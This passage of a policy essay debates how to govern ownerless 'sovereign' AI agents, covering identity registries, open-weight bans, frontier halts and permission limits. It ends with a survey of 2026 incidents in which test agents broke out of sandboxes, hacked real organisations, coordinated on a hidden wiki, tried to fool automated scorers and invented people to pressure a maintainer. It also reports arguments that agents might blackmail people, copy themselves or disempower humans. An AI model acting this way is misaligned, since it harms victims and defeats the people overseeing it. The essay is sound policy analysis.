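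Ball's tolerance follows from how he expects the agents to earn money. He expects some to do odd jobs on freelance sites, where competition between agents will push prices down until the work barely covers the cost of computing. He thinks crime will sometimes pay better. Besides ordinary theft, he imagines agents searching public and semi-public data for evidence of affairs and other secrets, then using it for blackmail. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent could drift into crime without anyone intending it. An agent told to maximise revenue tries different tactics, finds that spam or phishing earns more, and refines whatever works.

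Ball argues that if the law shuts every sovereign agent out of legal work, the honest ones will be able to support themselves only through crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened many of the harms of producing, trafficking and using drugs. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay with the economist Tyler Cowen, Pearson describes a stronger version of the argument from the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein. They argue that if an agent has its own goals but no lawful way to pursue them, and knows that humans will shut it down if they catch it, its best strategy is to disempower or destroy them. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise raises the possibility of bringing such agents into the legal system by giving them the right to own themselves and make contracts.

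The comparison with drugs has a gap, though. Drug users keep buying when the trade becomes illegal, and their demand keeps dealers in business. An honest agent that loses its customers may just run out of money and stop. Whether a ban increases crime depends on how many honest agents it turns into criminals and how many existing criminals it puts out of action. Let L be the number of honest agents and C the number of criminal ones. Let p be the share of honest agents that turn to crime under a ban, and q the share of criminal agents that disappear because nobody may sell an ownerless agent a server. Then the number of criminal agents rises only if

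pL > qC

If there are 900 honest agents and 100 criminal ones, with p at 5% and q at 30%, the ban turns 45 honest agents into criminals and removes 30 existing criminals. If there are only 100 honest agents, it turns 5 into criminals and still removes 30. These figures are invented, but they show that Ball's argument gets stronger as the honest population grows. A ban that took effect before any honest agents existed would push none into crime, although it might discourage people from building them.

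Another difficulty is that if legal work pays only enough to survive, as Ball's economics imply, access to it is a poor reward for good behaviour. An agent seeking more money has a reason to steal whether or not the law tolerates its existence. Legal standing would have to offer something better. Pearson and Cowen suggest this might be the ability to buy property, back enforceable contracts and keep money safely in a bank, which agents can't do with wealth held outside the legal system.

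Ball also compares the agents to a new species entering an ecosystem. Trees produce oxygen as a by-product of staying alive, and agents might similarly do useful work almost for free to keep running. Ecosystems also have predators and parasites, and he thinks human institutions will determine which way of life prevails among agents. But the comparison supports border controls at least as well as it supports coexistence. Countries inspect cargo and quarantine plants even though some pests will eventually get in, because fewer and later arrivals do less damage.

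Selection may not favour the helpful agents either. Pearson and Cowen fear that once agents can hold wealth, the most ruthless will end up with most of it, and more scrupulous ones will have to copy them to keep up. They think a market based on reputation could prevent this, because a known cheat loses trading partners. That only works if cheats can't return under new names.

### A number for every agent

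Ball's identity scheme is supposed to solve this problem. Every agent would keep a unique identifier for life, as Americans keep their Social Security numbers. The identifier would let others trace the agent's actions to a responsible party, so human users would need identifiers too. What each party had to reveal would depend on what it was doing.

| Who is acting | What others can check | Treatment |
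|---|---|---|
| A person speaking online | At most, that the account belongs to a human | May stay anonymous |
| A person renting large-scale computing or ordering synthetic DNA | The person's identity | No anonymous purchases |
| An agent working for a person | Which person it belongs to | The person answers for negligence or misuse |
| A lawful sovereign agent | The agent's own identifier | May trade, with limits on property and physical equipment |
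| A criminal sovereign agent | The agent's identifier, on a blacklist | Loses access to lawful business and to its assets |

Ball wants to protect anonymous speech because he thinks a society without it lacks real freedom of expression. A website could confirm that a human had opened an account without learning who that person was.

The limits on property and equipment would make it harder for ownerless agents to change the physical world. The obvious way around them is to pay a person to do the work. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform on which agents already hire people for physical tasks, so the rule would have to cover a hired driver as well as the agent.

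It is harder to say what the number should be attached to. Pearson and Cowen note that one agent's software loop can call several models, and that many loops with different memories can call the same model. They quote the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who likes to ask whether it is "an" AI or "some" AI. Ball expects agents to work in swarms that mix models from different companies and spread across dozens of cloud providers, which would make them even harder to count.

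One way around the problem is to identify corporations instead of counting the agents that act through them. Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose this in *How to Count AIs*, which Pearson and Cowen discuss. An authority issues a digital certificate of incorporation containing a public key, and whoever holds the matching private key can sign as that corporation. A seller can then check the signature without knowing what kind of software produced it. But when a court punishes the corporation, the penalty may not affect the software that made the decision. The proposal also assumes a human owner on record, which a sovereign agent lacks.

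Ball suggests, partly as a thought experiment, that the identifier could cover a whole family of models. If agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol proved especially prone to crime, the authorities could blacklist every sovereign agent that used it, anywhere in the world. He says the threshold would need to be much higher than one offence. He expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and the penalty is meant to give those agents a reason to align their successors well.

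This seems the weakest part of the scheme. It works only if those research agents care what happens to ownerless copies of later models. A competitor could get a family blacklisted by committing crimes with it. People can also fine-tune a model or merge it with another until nobody can tell which family it belongs to, and a seller usually can't see which model is behind an agent anyway. Hu and Rong describe hardware that might help with this last problem. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a chip that can prove cryptographically which code is running inside it. But the seal would also stop the machine's owner from inspecting or altering a criminal agent.

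A blacklist doesn't settle who pays the victims. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* predicted after the Hugging Face hack that someone would have to be liable when agents cause damage. Qu and colleagues would consider giving a sovereign agent a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine it, seize its funds or make it carry insurance. They would also keep the people who enabled or profited from its release liable, because otherwise people could escape blame by releasing an agent. Ball's scheme needs a similar addition, because without one a person who launches a sovereign agent faces less liability than one who keeps an agent and supervises it badly.

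Ball acknowledges that nobody is close to building any of this. He thinks a project led by the US government would probably fail, because the government lacks competence and Americans distrust federal identification schemes. A start-up or non-profit that doesn't exist yet might do better, he thinks, with government as a partner. But he fears that any meaningful governance of AI depends on a scheme like this. Another reader of the essay worried that showing who was accountable for a decision would make people too comfortable about whether the decision was right.

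### How many agents, and how soon

Even if some sovereign agents will exist, a law could still change how many there are and when they arrive, just as laws against burglary make a difference even though every country has burglars. Ball himself calls the eventual number deeply unclear. Operating independently may be so unprofitable that few agents manage it, or they may spread on an unimaginable scale.

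How much a restriction on new launches would achieve depends on the race between copying and takedown that Qu and colleagues describe. Suppose each agent starts s new copies a day on average, defenders remove a share d of all agents each day, and r entirely new agents get loose each day through accidents or deliberate releases. The population N then changes at the rate

dN/dt = r + (s − d)N

If defenders remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves (d > s), the population settles at r/(d − s). If each agent copies itself every ten days on average and is removed after five, s is 0.1 and d is 0.2. One launch a day then sustains about ten agents, and ten launches a day sustain about a hundred. A law that halved launches would halve the population for as long as it stayed in force.

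If the two rates are swapped, a law that prevented nine launches in ten would delay the population from reaching any given large size by only about 23 days (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 0.1). The delay would be longer if the agents multiplied more slowly, and would exceed three years if their population took a year to double.

Restrictions on launching agents are therefore most useful in the world Ball hopes for, where hosts, payment firms and police can remove criminal agents faster than they multiply. Where agents copy themselves faster than they can be removed, a restriction may bring only weeks of delay, but blacklisting fails there too. It is hard to find a version of this model in which inevitability makes upstream control pointless but Ball's own remedy still works.

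The best reply on his side is that even a small number of agents can do great harm. Qu and colleagues cite early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. A single agent that multiplies faster than defenders can remove it might be enough. That is a good reason to prepare even if a ban works fairly well, but it is also a reason to delay the first such agent as long as possible.

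Delay ought to appeal to Ball, because the institutions he wants don't exist. If a restriction on open weights held back capable sovereign agents by two years, there would be two more years to build an identity system. He could answer that nobody might use the extra time. He has a very low opinion of how seriously any governing class has thought about AI, and legislators who had just passed a ban might believe they had dealt with the problem. He also thinks more open models might help people defend themselves, in which case the restriction would weaken their defenses.

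A ban on open weights would also affect some routes more than others. It would do nothing about a closed model that escaped from its developer. According to the summary of Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents* in CNAS's *Reports*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. A ban would do more to prevent deliberate release, since people who want to launch an agent that no company can switch off have an obvious use for downloadable weights. Some of the people Ball has met might still get weights, but others would presumably give up.

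### Whether other countries would have to join

Ball dismisses alignment as a solution because nobody can impose it on every AI company. An identity scheme faces the same problem with many more companies, since cloud hosts, exchanges and online marketplaces would all have to check identifiers. If hosts in one country refused to rent an agent a server, it could rent one in another. Pearson and Cowen expect agents to shop around for favourable laws as corporations do, but without needing teams of lawyers.

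Governments already disagree about the legal status of AI agents. In early summer 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage their own corporations and bear responsibility for them. Several US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood. If both ideas became law, the same agent could be a company in Argentina and have no legal standing in parts of the United States. American platforms would have to decide whether to recognize its Argentine registration.

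Ball's answer here is better than his answer on numbers. A ban on publishing weights loses much of its effect if even one capable developer abroad ignores it, but a registration rule can start in one large market and cover the servers and shops there from the first day. Each additional market that adopts the rule leaves unregistered agents with fewer places to operate. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, whom Pearson and Cowen quote, argues that the cost of operating outside lawful infrastructure "rises with every provider that complies".

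The advantage is real for trade but much smaller for attacks. An agent selling its services in Germany has to satisfy German buyers, and German rules can reach it. But an agent can hack a German hospital from a server in any country with an internet connection. A country that refuses to check identities therefore weakens protection against such attacks nearly as much as one that refuses to stop publishing weights.

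Other governments would also have to trust whoever ran the blacklist. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball complained that American officials had imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had told him they feared the Americans would turn the models off when they got angry, and this confirmed their fear. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes that debates about AI in many middle powers and emerging economies centre on dependency and market concentration rather than rogue agents. A government with those priorities might join a neutral registry to trade, but it would have less reason to join one that let Washington freeze its companies' dealings at short notice.

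### Why a criminal agent would register

A registration scheme probably wouldn't catch determined agents, and would mostly catch those that were law-abiding to begin with. Pearson and Cowen accept that a determined agent could avoid registration by using stolen credentials, privately owned hardware or uncooperative providers.

Ball's defenders can answer that the scheme can work even if criminals don't register, as long as being unregistered is itself conspicuous. Car thieves don't apply for number plates, but police stop cars without them. Rajagopalan borrows the idea from maritime law, which allows enforcement against a ship solely because it has no nationality. An agent that couldn't show a registration would be presumed unlawful, and every compliant provider could refuse to serve it. Pearson and Cowen would start with computing power, which every agent needs. They also suggest making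 anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for what it does.

This is a good answer, but it brings Ball much closer to prohibition than his remarks about drugs suggest. If no lawful business will deal with an unregistered agent, that agent is under pressure to turn to crime, as it would be under a ban. Unlike a ban, this system lets an honest agent escape the pressure by registering, provided that registration is easy. Pearson and Cowen would make agents deposit money first, so that courts had something to seize. Unless someone lends an agent the deposit, it has to earn the money before it registers, while every compliant business is supposed to refuse to deal with it.

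An agent could also pay a person to open an account and pretend to be its owner. This would defeat the separation between owned and ownerless agents on paper, but it would give the police somebody to arrest. That would help less if the person were poor, deceived or in a country that wouldn't cooperate.

Freezing assets deters only agents that have something to lose. The economist Steven Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem*, in which raising a penalty beyond what the offender can pay adds no deterrence. An agent with $200 risks only $200, however much damage it does. If it trades under twenty identities, it may risk only a twentieth of its wealth each time. Pearson and Cowen imagine an agent that edits its own instructions to ignore fines, though they doubt this would be easy for an agent that needs money to keep running. Even when seizure fails to deter, the money can compensate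 the victims.

Enforcement would need a lot of AI, because human courts could not keep up with agents that can act far more often than people and create subagents to help them. Pearson and Cowen worry that the AI systems doing the policing might collude with the agents they police. Ball's premise that alignment can't reach every developer does not rule out AI enforcement, since a registry needs only some trustworthy systems to run it. But those systems would have to be capable enough to catch the most capable criminal agents, and Pearson and Cowen point out that such capable overseers could themselves be a threat.

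## Views that put the intervention somewhere else

Some people think both camps want to intervene at the wrong stage. One group would act earlier and stop the largest AI companies from training more capable models, open or closed. Another would mostly leave models alone and regulate what agents can access, such as passwords, the open internet and the systems around a test.

### Stopping at the frontier

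The case for a halt rests on the danger of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. danielms considers this the biggest danger AI currently poses, because it could end with a system that nobody can contain. He says open-weight models won't start the process soon because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work for long enough. A smaller laboratory that downloaded one would also lack the computing power for the research and training. Only a few very well-equipped companies could then start it, and he doesn't expect them to stop unless a government threatens them.

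*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic openly intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI within about two years, while people read the results and review reports. Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up this work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with programming. On a simple reading, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra year, and Anthropic would have made 1.2 years' progress without it. METR calls the figure very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic, which commissioned the study, redacted the most useful evidence.

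After a speed-up of this size, AI progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier. If AI ability doubles in a year and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, barring physical limits. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer, progress keeps slowing even if AI does all the research. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real and expected at least a year of rapid progress, but argues that it won't lead to a sudden take-off. If he is right, an immediate halt is much less urgent.

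danielms also says that the gap between the companies' internal models and open ones is probably widening, whereas Hedlin says that open models are catching up with the best American closed ones. Both could be right. At the midpoints of AISI's estimates, the frontier lag for hacking fell from about eight months to five and a half. But if the frontier now moves twice as fast, five and a half months cover as much ground as eleven did before. This is only a rough reconciliation, because METR's figure is for one company's general benchmarks and AISI's is for hacking. For defenders who need time to repair software, the lag in months matters more. The difference in ability matters more for whether an open model could take over AI research.

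Halting frontier development also makes more sense if the leading companies can't control their own models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open weights wouldn't be ruining a situation that the big companies had under control.

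David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded the non-profit Evitable, calls for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and development. In his Guardian column *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026), he points out that the software for turning a chatbot into an agent is open source, as are powerful models such as DeepSeek's. He thinks it will be difficult to stop people from handing control to agents, and he concludes that rogue agents must never become capable enough to threaten humanity. Dean Ball starts from a similar premise but concludes that society has to adapt.

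Krueger's limits would apply to training, so they would cover both open and closed models. For future models, this is stricter than what most advocates of restricting open weights ask for, since they would let a company train a dangerous model as long as it kept the weights private.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The closest American bill to this is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September.

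The permanent part bans developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

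The temporary part would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

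The threshold is lower than it sounds. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach it in about a month:

10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama-3-405B, which it published in 2024. An American company training a large open model would therefore have to stop during the pause. The phrase "can easily be modified" would also affect open models most, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify them. This halt would therefore restrict open weights, although a frontier halt doesn't have to.

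Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who share the sponsors' worries reject the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps even for years, but he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

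Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) also objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Roll Call reports that the bill forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons. AI agents have already shown at least the first of these. Techdirt recounts an AISI test in which they invented human identities to manipulate people. If these traits are grounds for a ban, the objection is good and much of today's market would be illegal. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and a list of signs that triggered an inspection would be much easier to defend than a ban.

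### If only one country stops

Casar acknowledges that some people object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If American companies stopped and Chinese developers kept going at the same pace, the frontier lag could close within about half a year, leaving open-weight models as the most capable in the world. Chinese progress might slow without new American models to distil, but a one-sided halt would still undermine the argument that open models are too far behind to worry about, and would use up the warning time Alexander counts on.

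Sanders wants an agreement with China and compares the task to nuclear arms control in the Cold War. The bill would make such agreements American policy and would also use export controls. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a mathematical model of competing AI firms in which stopping depends on trust. When trust is low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Better information about rivals can at first make stopping less likely, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the others have stopped. Once detection is fast enough, the firms have reason to stop without outside enforcement.

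This somewhat supports danielms' view that the companies won't restrain themselves, and suggests that disclosure alone may not be enough. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Unless the evaluators can detect and report a broken promise quickly, each company may still prefer to wait for the others.

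In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) replied with almost the reverse of an open-weight ban. He wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He says this would slow AI development, presumably because companies would spend less on models that competitors could run for free. But the law would exempt internal models, so self-improvement inside companies could continue, and they would have a new reason to keep their best models to themselves. The law would also give the best public models to anyone who wanted to launch a sovereign agent.

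A government could instead regulate the self-improvement loop without stopping all frontier work. *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, proposes requirements that increase as AI does a larger share of the research.

| What the AI does | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated runs and stored logs |
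| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and permissions; outside tests |
| Does most of the research | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development; the strictest security and joint international evaluation |

The essay also calls for separating the steps, so that a system couldn't both propose a change to itself and judge the result, and for human approval of every major change. Piper says OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for the fourth row. Rules triggered by publication wouldn't cover any of this work. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

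### The models already published

Even a worldwide halt would leave existing open-weight models in circulation. The department proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from a company's own model, but it would have to find each downloaded copy separately.

An old model doesn't necessarily become safer with time, either. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, points out that later safety work doesn't improve earlier models, and that some abilities, particularly biological ones, will be just as deadly in 2035. Hacking skills should lose some value as software makers repair old flaws. But a halt would also freeze the closed models that help find those flaws, while users of open models could keep fine-tuning theirs, which can add a lot to a model's abilities, as GLM-5.3 showed.

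danielms could accept all this, because his claim is that open models aren't the *immediate* problem. If runaway self-improvement is close, a few persistent agents built on today's models are a much smaller danger. As a ranking of risks, that is reasonable. It still leaves governments without a policy for those agents.

### Regulating what agents can reach

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, thinks the debate focuses too much on the decision to release a model. In *Responsibility follows control*, he points out that a model can write a command to change a database, but the command works only if the surrounding software and the database allow it. The people who build an agent decide which tools it has, what it may do without approval and whether anyone can undo its actions. Buytaert would place legal duties on whoever controls each of these choices.

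Krueger recounts an incident that shows what such controls can do. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence, had to run to her computer because an agent was deleting her inbox. If the software had asked for approval before deleting anything, or kept the messages recoverable, the mistake would have been trivial, even with the same model.

Limiting agents' permissions could also stop some of them from becoming sovereign. Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its cloud storage. With an administrator's key, the agent could create new accounts, rent servers and copy itself to them. If its key opened only one storage folder and expired after an hour, it would have to break into a system first. Krueger suggests a broader rule requiring developers to give each AI system a clear, limited purpose and show that it is fit for that purpose. Developers could also report overall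 usage figures, which would show whether customers were mostly using the system for something else.

Laboratories need similar rules, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face came out of a test. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in both the frontier companies' cybersecurity and the regulation of AI. A containment rule could require test networks with no route to the internet, passwords that work nowhere else, and monitoring software that the agent can't reach.

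Strict isolation protects outsiders during a test but makes the results a weaker guide to what will happen after release. Krueger warns that systems which seem safe when tested alone may behave dangerously on an internet full of other agents, and that nobody can reproduce such an environment for testing. Human approval has limits too, because if AI systems run most of the research, the people approving their actions may see little beyond the reports those systems write.

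Buytaert compares his approach to road safety, where carmakers must meet standards, drivers need licences and bars can be liable for serving drunk customers who later cause harm. He would allow publication by default and let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be.

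His test would rarely block a model that mainly helps agents to persist. He excludes fraud and ordinary abuse from catastrophic harm, so an agent that supported itself through small thefts wouldn't count as catastrophic, however hard it was to remove. Comparing each model with those already available also lets the accepted level of risk rise gradually, as critics said when OpenAI used similar reasoning to release gpt-oss. And if a developer abroad is about to publish an equivalent model, each government can conclude that blocking its own developer's model would achieve little.

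The biggest gap is deliberate release. Permissions restrain an agent only while somebody wants to restrain it, and a person who wants a sovereign agent will give it every password and tool it needs. Buytaert would hold that person responsible, which is fair, but the police may never find them, and the agent would keep running even if they did. Cloud and payment companies might still refuse to serve it. If they don't, the developer who published the weights may be the last person who could have prevented the harm without the releaser's cooperation. Buytaert concedes that for a catastrophically dangerous model, publication could be the last moment of meaningful control. By his own principle, the developer would then be responsible.

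## Do persistent agents need open weights?

Persistent agents don't strictly need open weights, because a closed model will keep responding to them until its developer notices and acts. The developer's ability to cut off access only helps if it finds out in time, and in 2026 several companies found out late.

### Four routes to a persistent agent

An agent could persist on its developer's own servers, for example by continuing to use the company's chips unnoticed after a test. It could run its loop software elsewhere and rent access to a closed model like any other customer. A thief, or the agent itself, could copy a closed model's weights to outside machines. Or somebody could download an open-weight model and build the agent on that.

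| Route | Who can stop the agent | Would a ban on open weights remove the route? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's servers | The developer, by ending the run or taking the weights offline | No |
| Rented access to a closed model | The developer, by closing accounts; the host of the loop software | No, but it would take away a fallback |
| Stolen weights | The developer before the theft; afterwards, only those who control the machines, the money or the network | No |
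| Downloaded open weights | Only those who control the machines, the money or the network | Yes for future models, no for published ones |

A ban removes one of four routes, and only for models not yet published. How much that matters depends on the route, because an agent could last much longer on some than on others. On its developer's servers, an agent depends on hardware that the company owns and wants for other work. With rented access, it has to keep at least one account open. It could hold dozens under different names, which the developer would have to link, but every request would still pass through the developer's computers.

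Stolen weights work much like open ones, except that far fewer people have them. Stealing access to a model is different from stealing its weights. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum reportedly got into Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). They could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

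Agents can also combine routes. Many companies can host the same open-weight model and sell access to it, so an agent that loses its account with one host can open an account with another and keep using the same model. An agent that starts on a closed model can also install an open one as a backup. A ban might therefore shorten the life of some agents that started on closed models, and counting routes doesn't capture this effect.

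### The incidents of 2026

| Incident | Weights | When it happened | Who found it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in three organisations' systems | Closed | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 24 July |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Closed | From 24 May, for about two months | Outside researchers, late August |
| Gemini in three companies' systems | Closed | May | Google confirmed it around the start of October |
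| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | Closed | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July |
| Agents in a UK government test | Closed | 25–28 July | The testers, 28 July |
| Muse Spark 1.1 in another organisation's systems | Closed | By early August | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Kimi K3 leaving a test environment | Open | By early August | The firm running the test |

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of these, because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outsiders read the agents' transcripts. On 8 July, agents taking a hacking test got onto the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and kept extending their access until the 13th. Hugging Face announced a break-in on the 16th. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer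 worried about its own data. An alert about OpenAI's internal systems on the 19th led it to connect the attack with its own agents on the 20th, nine days after the break-in began and twelve days after the agents got online.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same kind of hacking test, and they decided they didn't need to stop it. After the package server crashed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew a password the agents had been sharing and restarted the tests. Agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

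For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at the evaluation group METR and the third at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of these had been stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

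The agents ran commands on machines belonging to Hugging Face and to a customer of a cloud company, but the models producing those commands stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the tests. OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes passwords, code and private datasets, but no model weights. What is known about containment comes largely from OpenAI. The investigators took no payment from the company, but they covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's own report.

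Even so, OpenAI took a while to find every copy. It had locked down the weights of the model family responsible by 23 July, but found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The "Hugging Face incident" also reached OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July the agents gained full control of a cluster of machines there and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. It is unclear whether any of these would have given access to the storage that held model weights, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents tried to get in. But a more capable model with the same access might steal weights from its developer.

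The agents' activity on the German wiki went unnoticed for much longer. DseWiki is a little-used programming site that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on the 24th, according to tbreak (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they used DseWiki as a private message board for roughly two months, trading answers to test questions and ways around restrictions. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, came across the message board in late August while searching the internet for traces of agents. The group told Reuters that it had counted more than 15,000 edits.

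Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a school chemistry class. Most of these finds are small, and nobody has established which company's agents were involved, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. In September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The discovery came about three months after the first successful edit, and it would probably have taken longer if nobody outside the company had looked.

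The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded much faster, though its own test caused the problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. A security alert on the morning of the 28th led staff to the activity, and they ended every run within an hour.

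AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. Some of the instructions were also wrong and led the agents to act as if they could complete the task only by breaking the rules. That explains part of the behaviour, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic found all six within a day of starting the review, but neither it nor the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed them before. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and the company says that none of them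 copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

In these runs, Mythos 5's attempt to get an email account for its attack bears directly on sovereign agents. The provider required a phone number. Although the model could attack real companies, it tried several ways of getting money for a number and all of them failed. It got an account anyway because it found a free email provider that didn't ask for a number.

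In Meta's case, a testing company called Irregular had left internet access open by mistake, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in its three incidents. The cases are therefore less independent than they look from a list of the laboratories involved, since some of the same testing arrangements may have led to several of them.

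Kimi K3 is the only open-weight model in the table, and its case was the mildest. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the company Frontier Security gave the model a hacking task, and it went online and copied the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* adds that the network settings had allowed connections to GitHub all along, so "escape" overstates what happened. Frontier Security's chief executive took the episode as a sign that Kimi lacks the internal guardrails of other models. One test seems like weak evidence for that, given that OpenAI's agents went after test answers much more aggressively.

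### What this record can't settle

A ban on open weights would not have prevented any of the six incidents with closed models. Anyone who proposes a ban as the main defence against rogue agents has to explain why the most serious publicly documented cases came from companies that keep their weights private.

But the record is also quite strongly biased towards closed models. Large companies run thousands of hacking tests, keep transcripts and come under pressure from senators and journalists to disclose what went wrong. Somebody running an open-weight agent on a rented server may keep no logs and has no reason to publish any. If such an agent broke into a company, the victim would see an attack by an unknown party. *Rogue AI*, a blog post by Furze, mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to "a swarm of open-source agents". That is thin evidence, and "open-source"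 could refer to the loop software instead of the model, but such cases would rarely come with a technical report.

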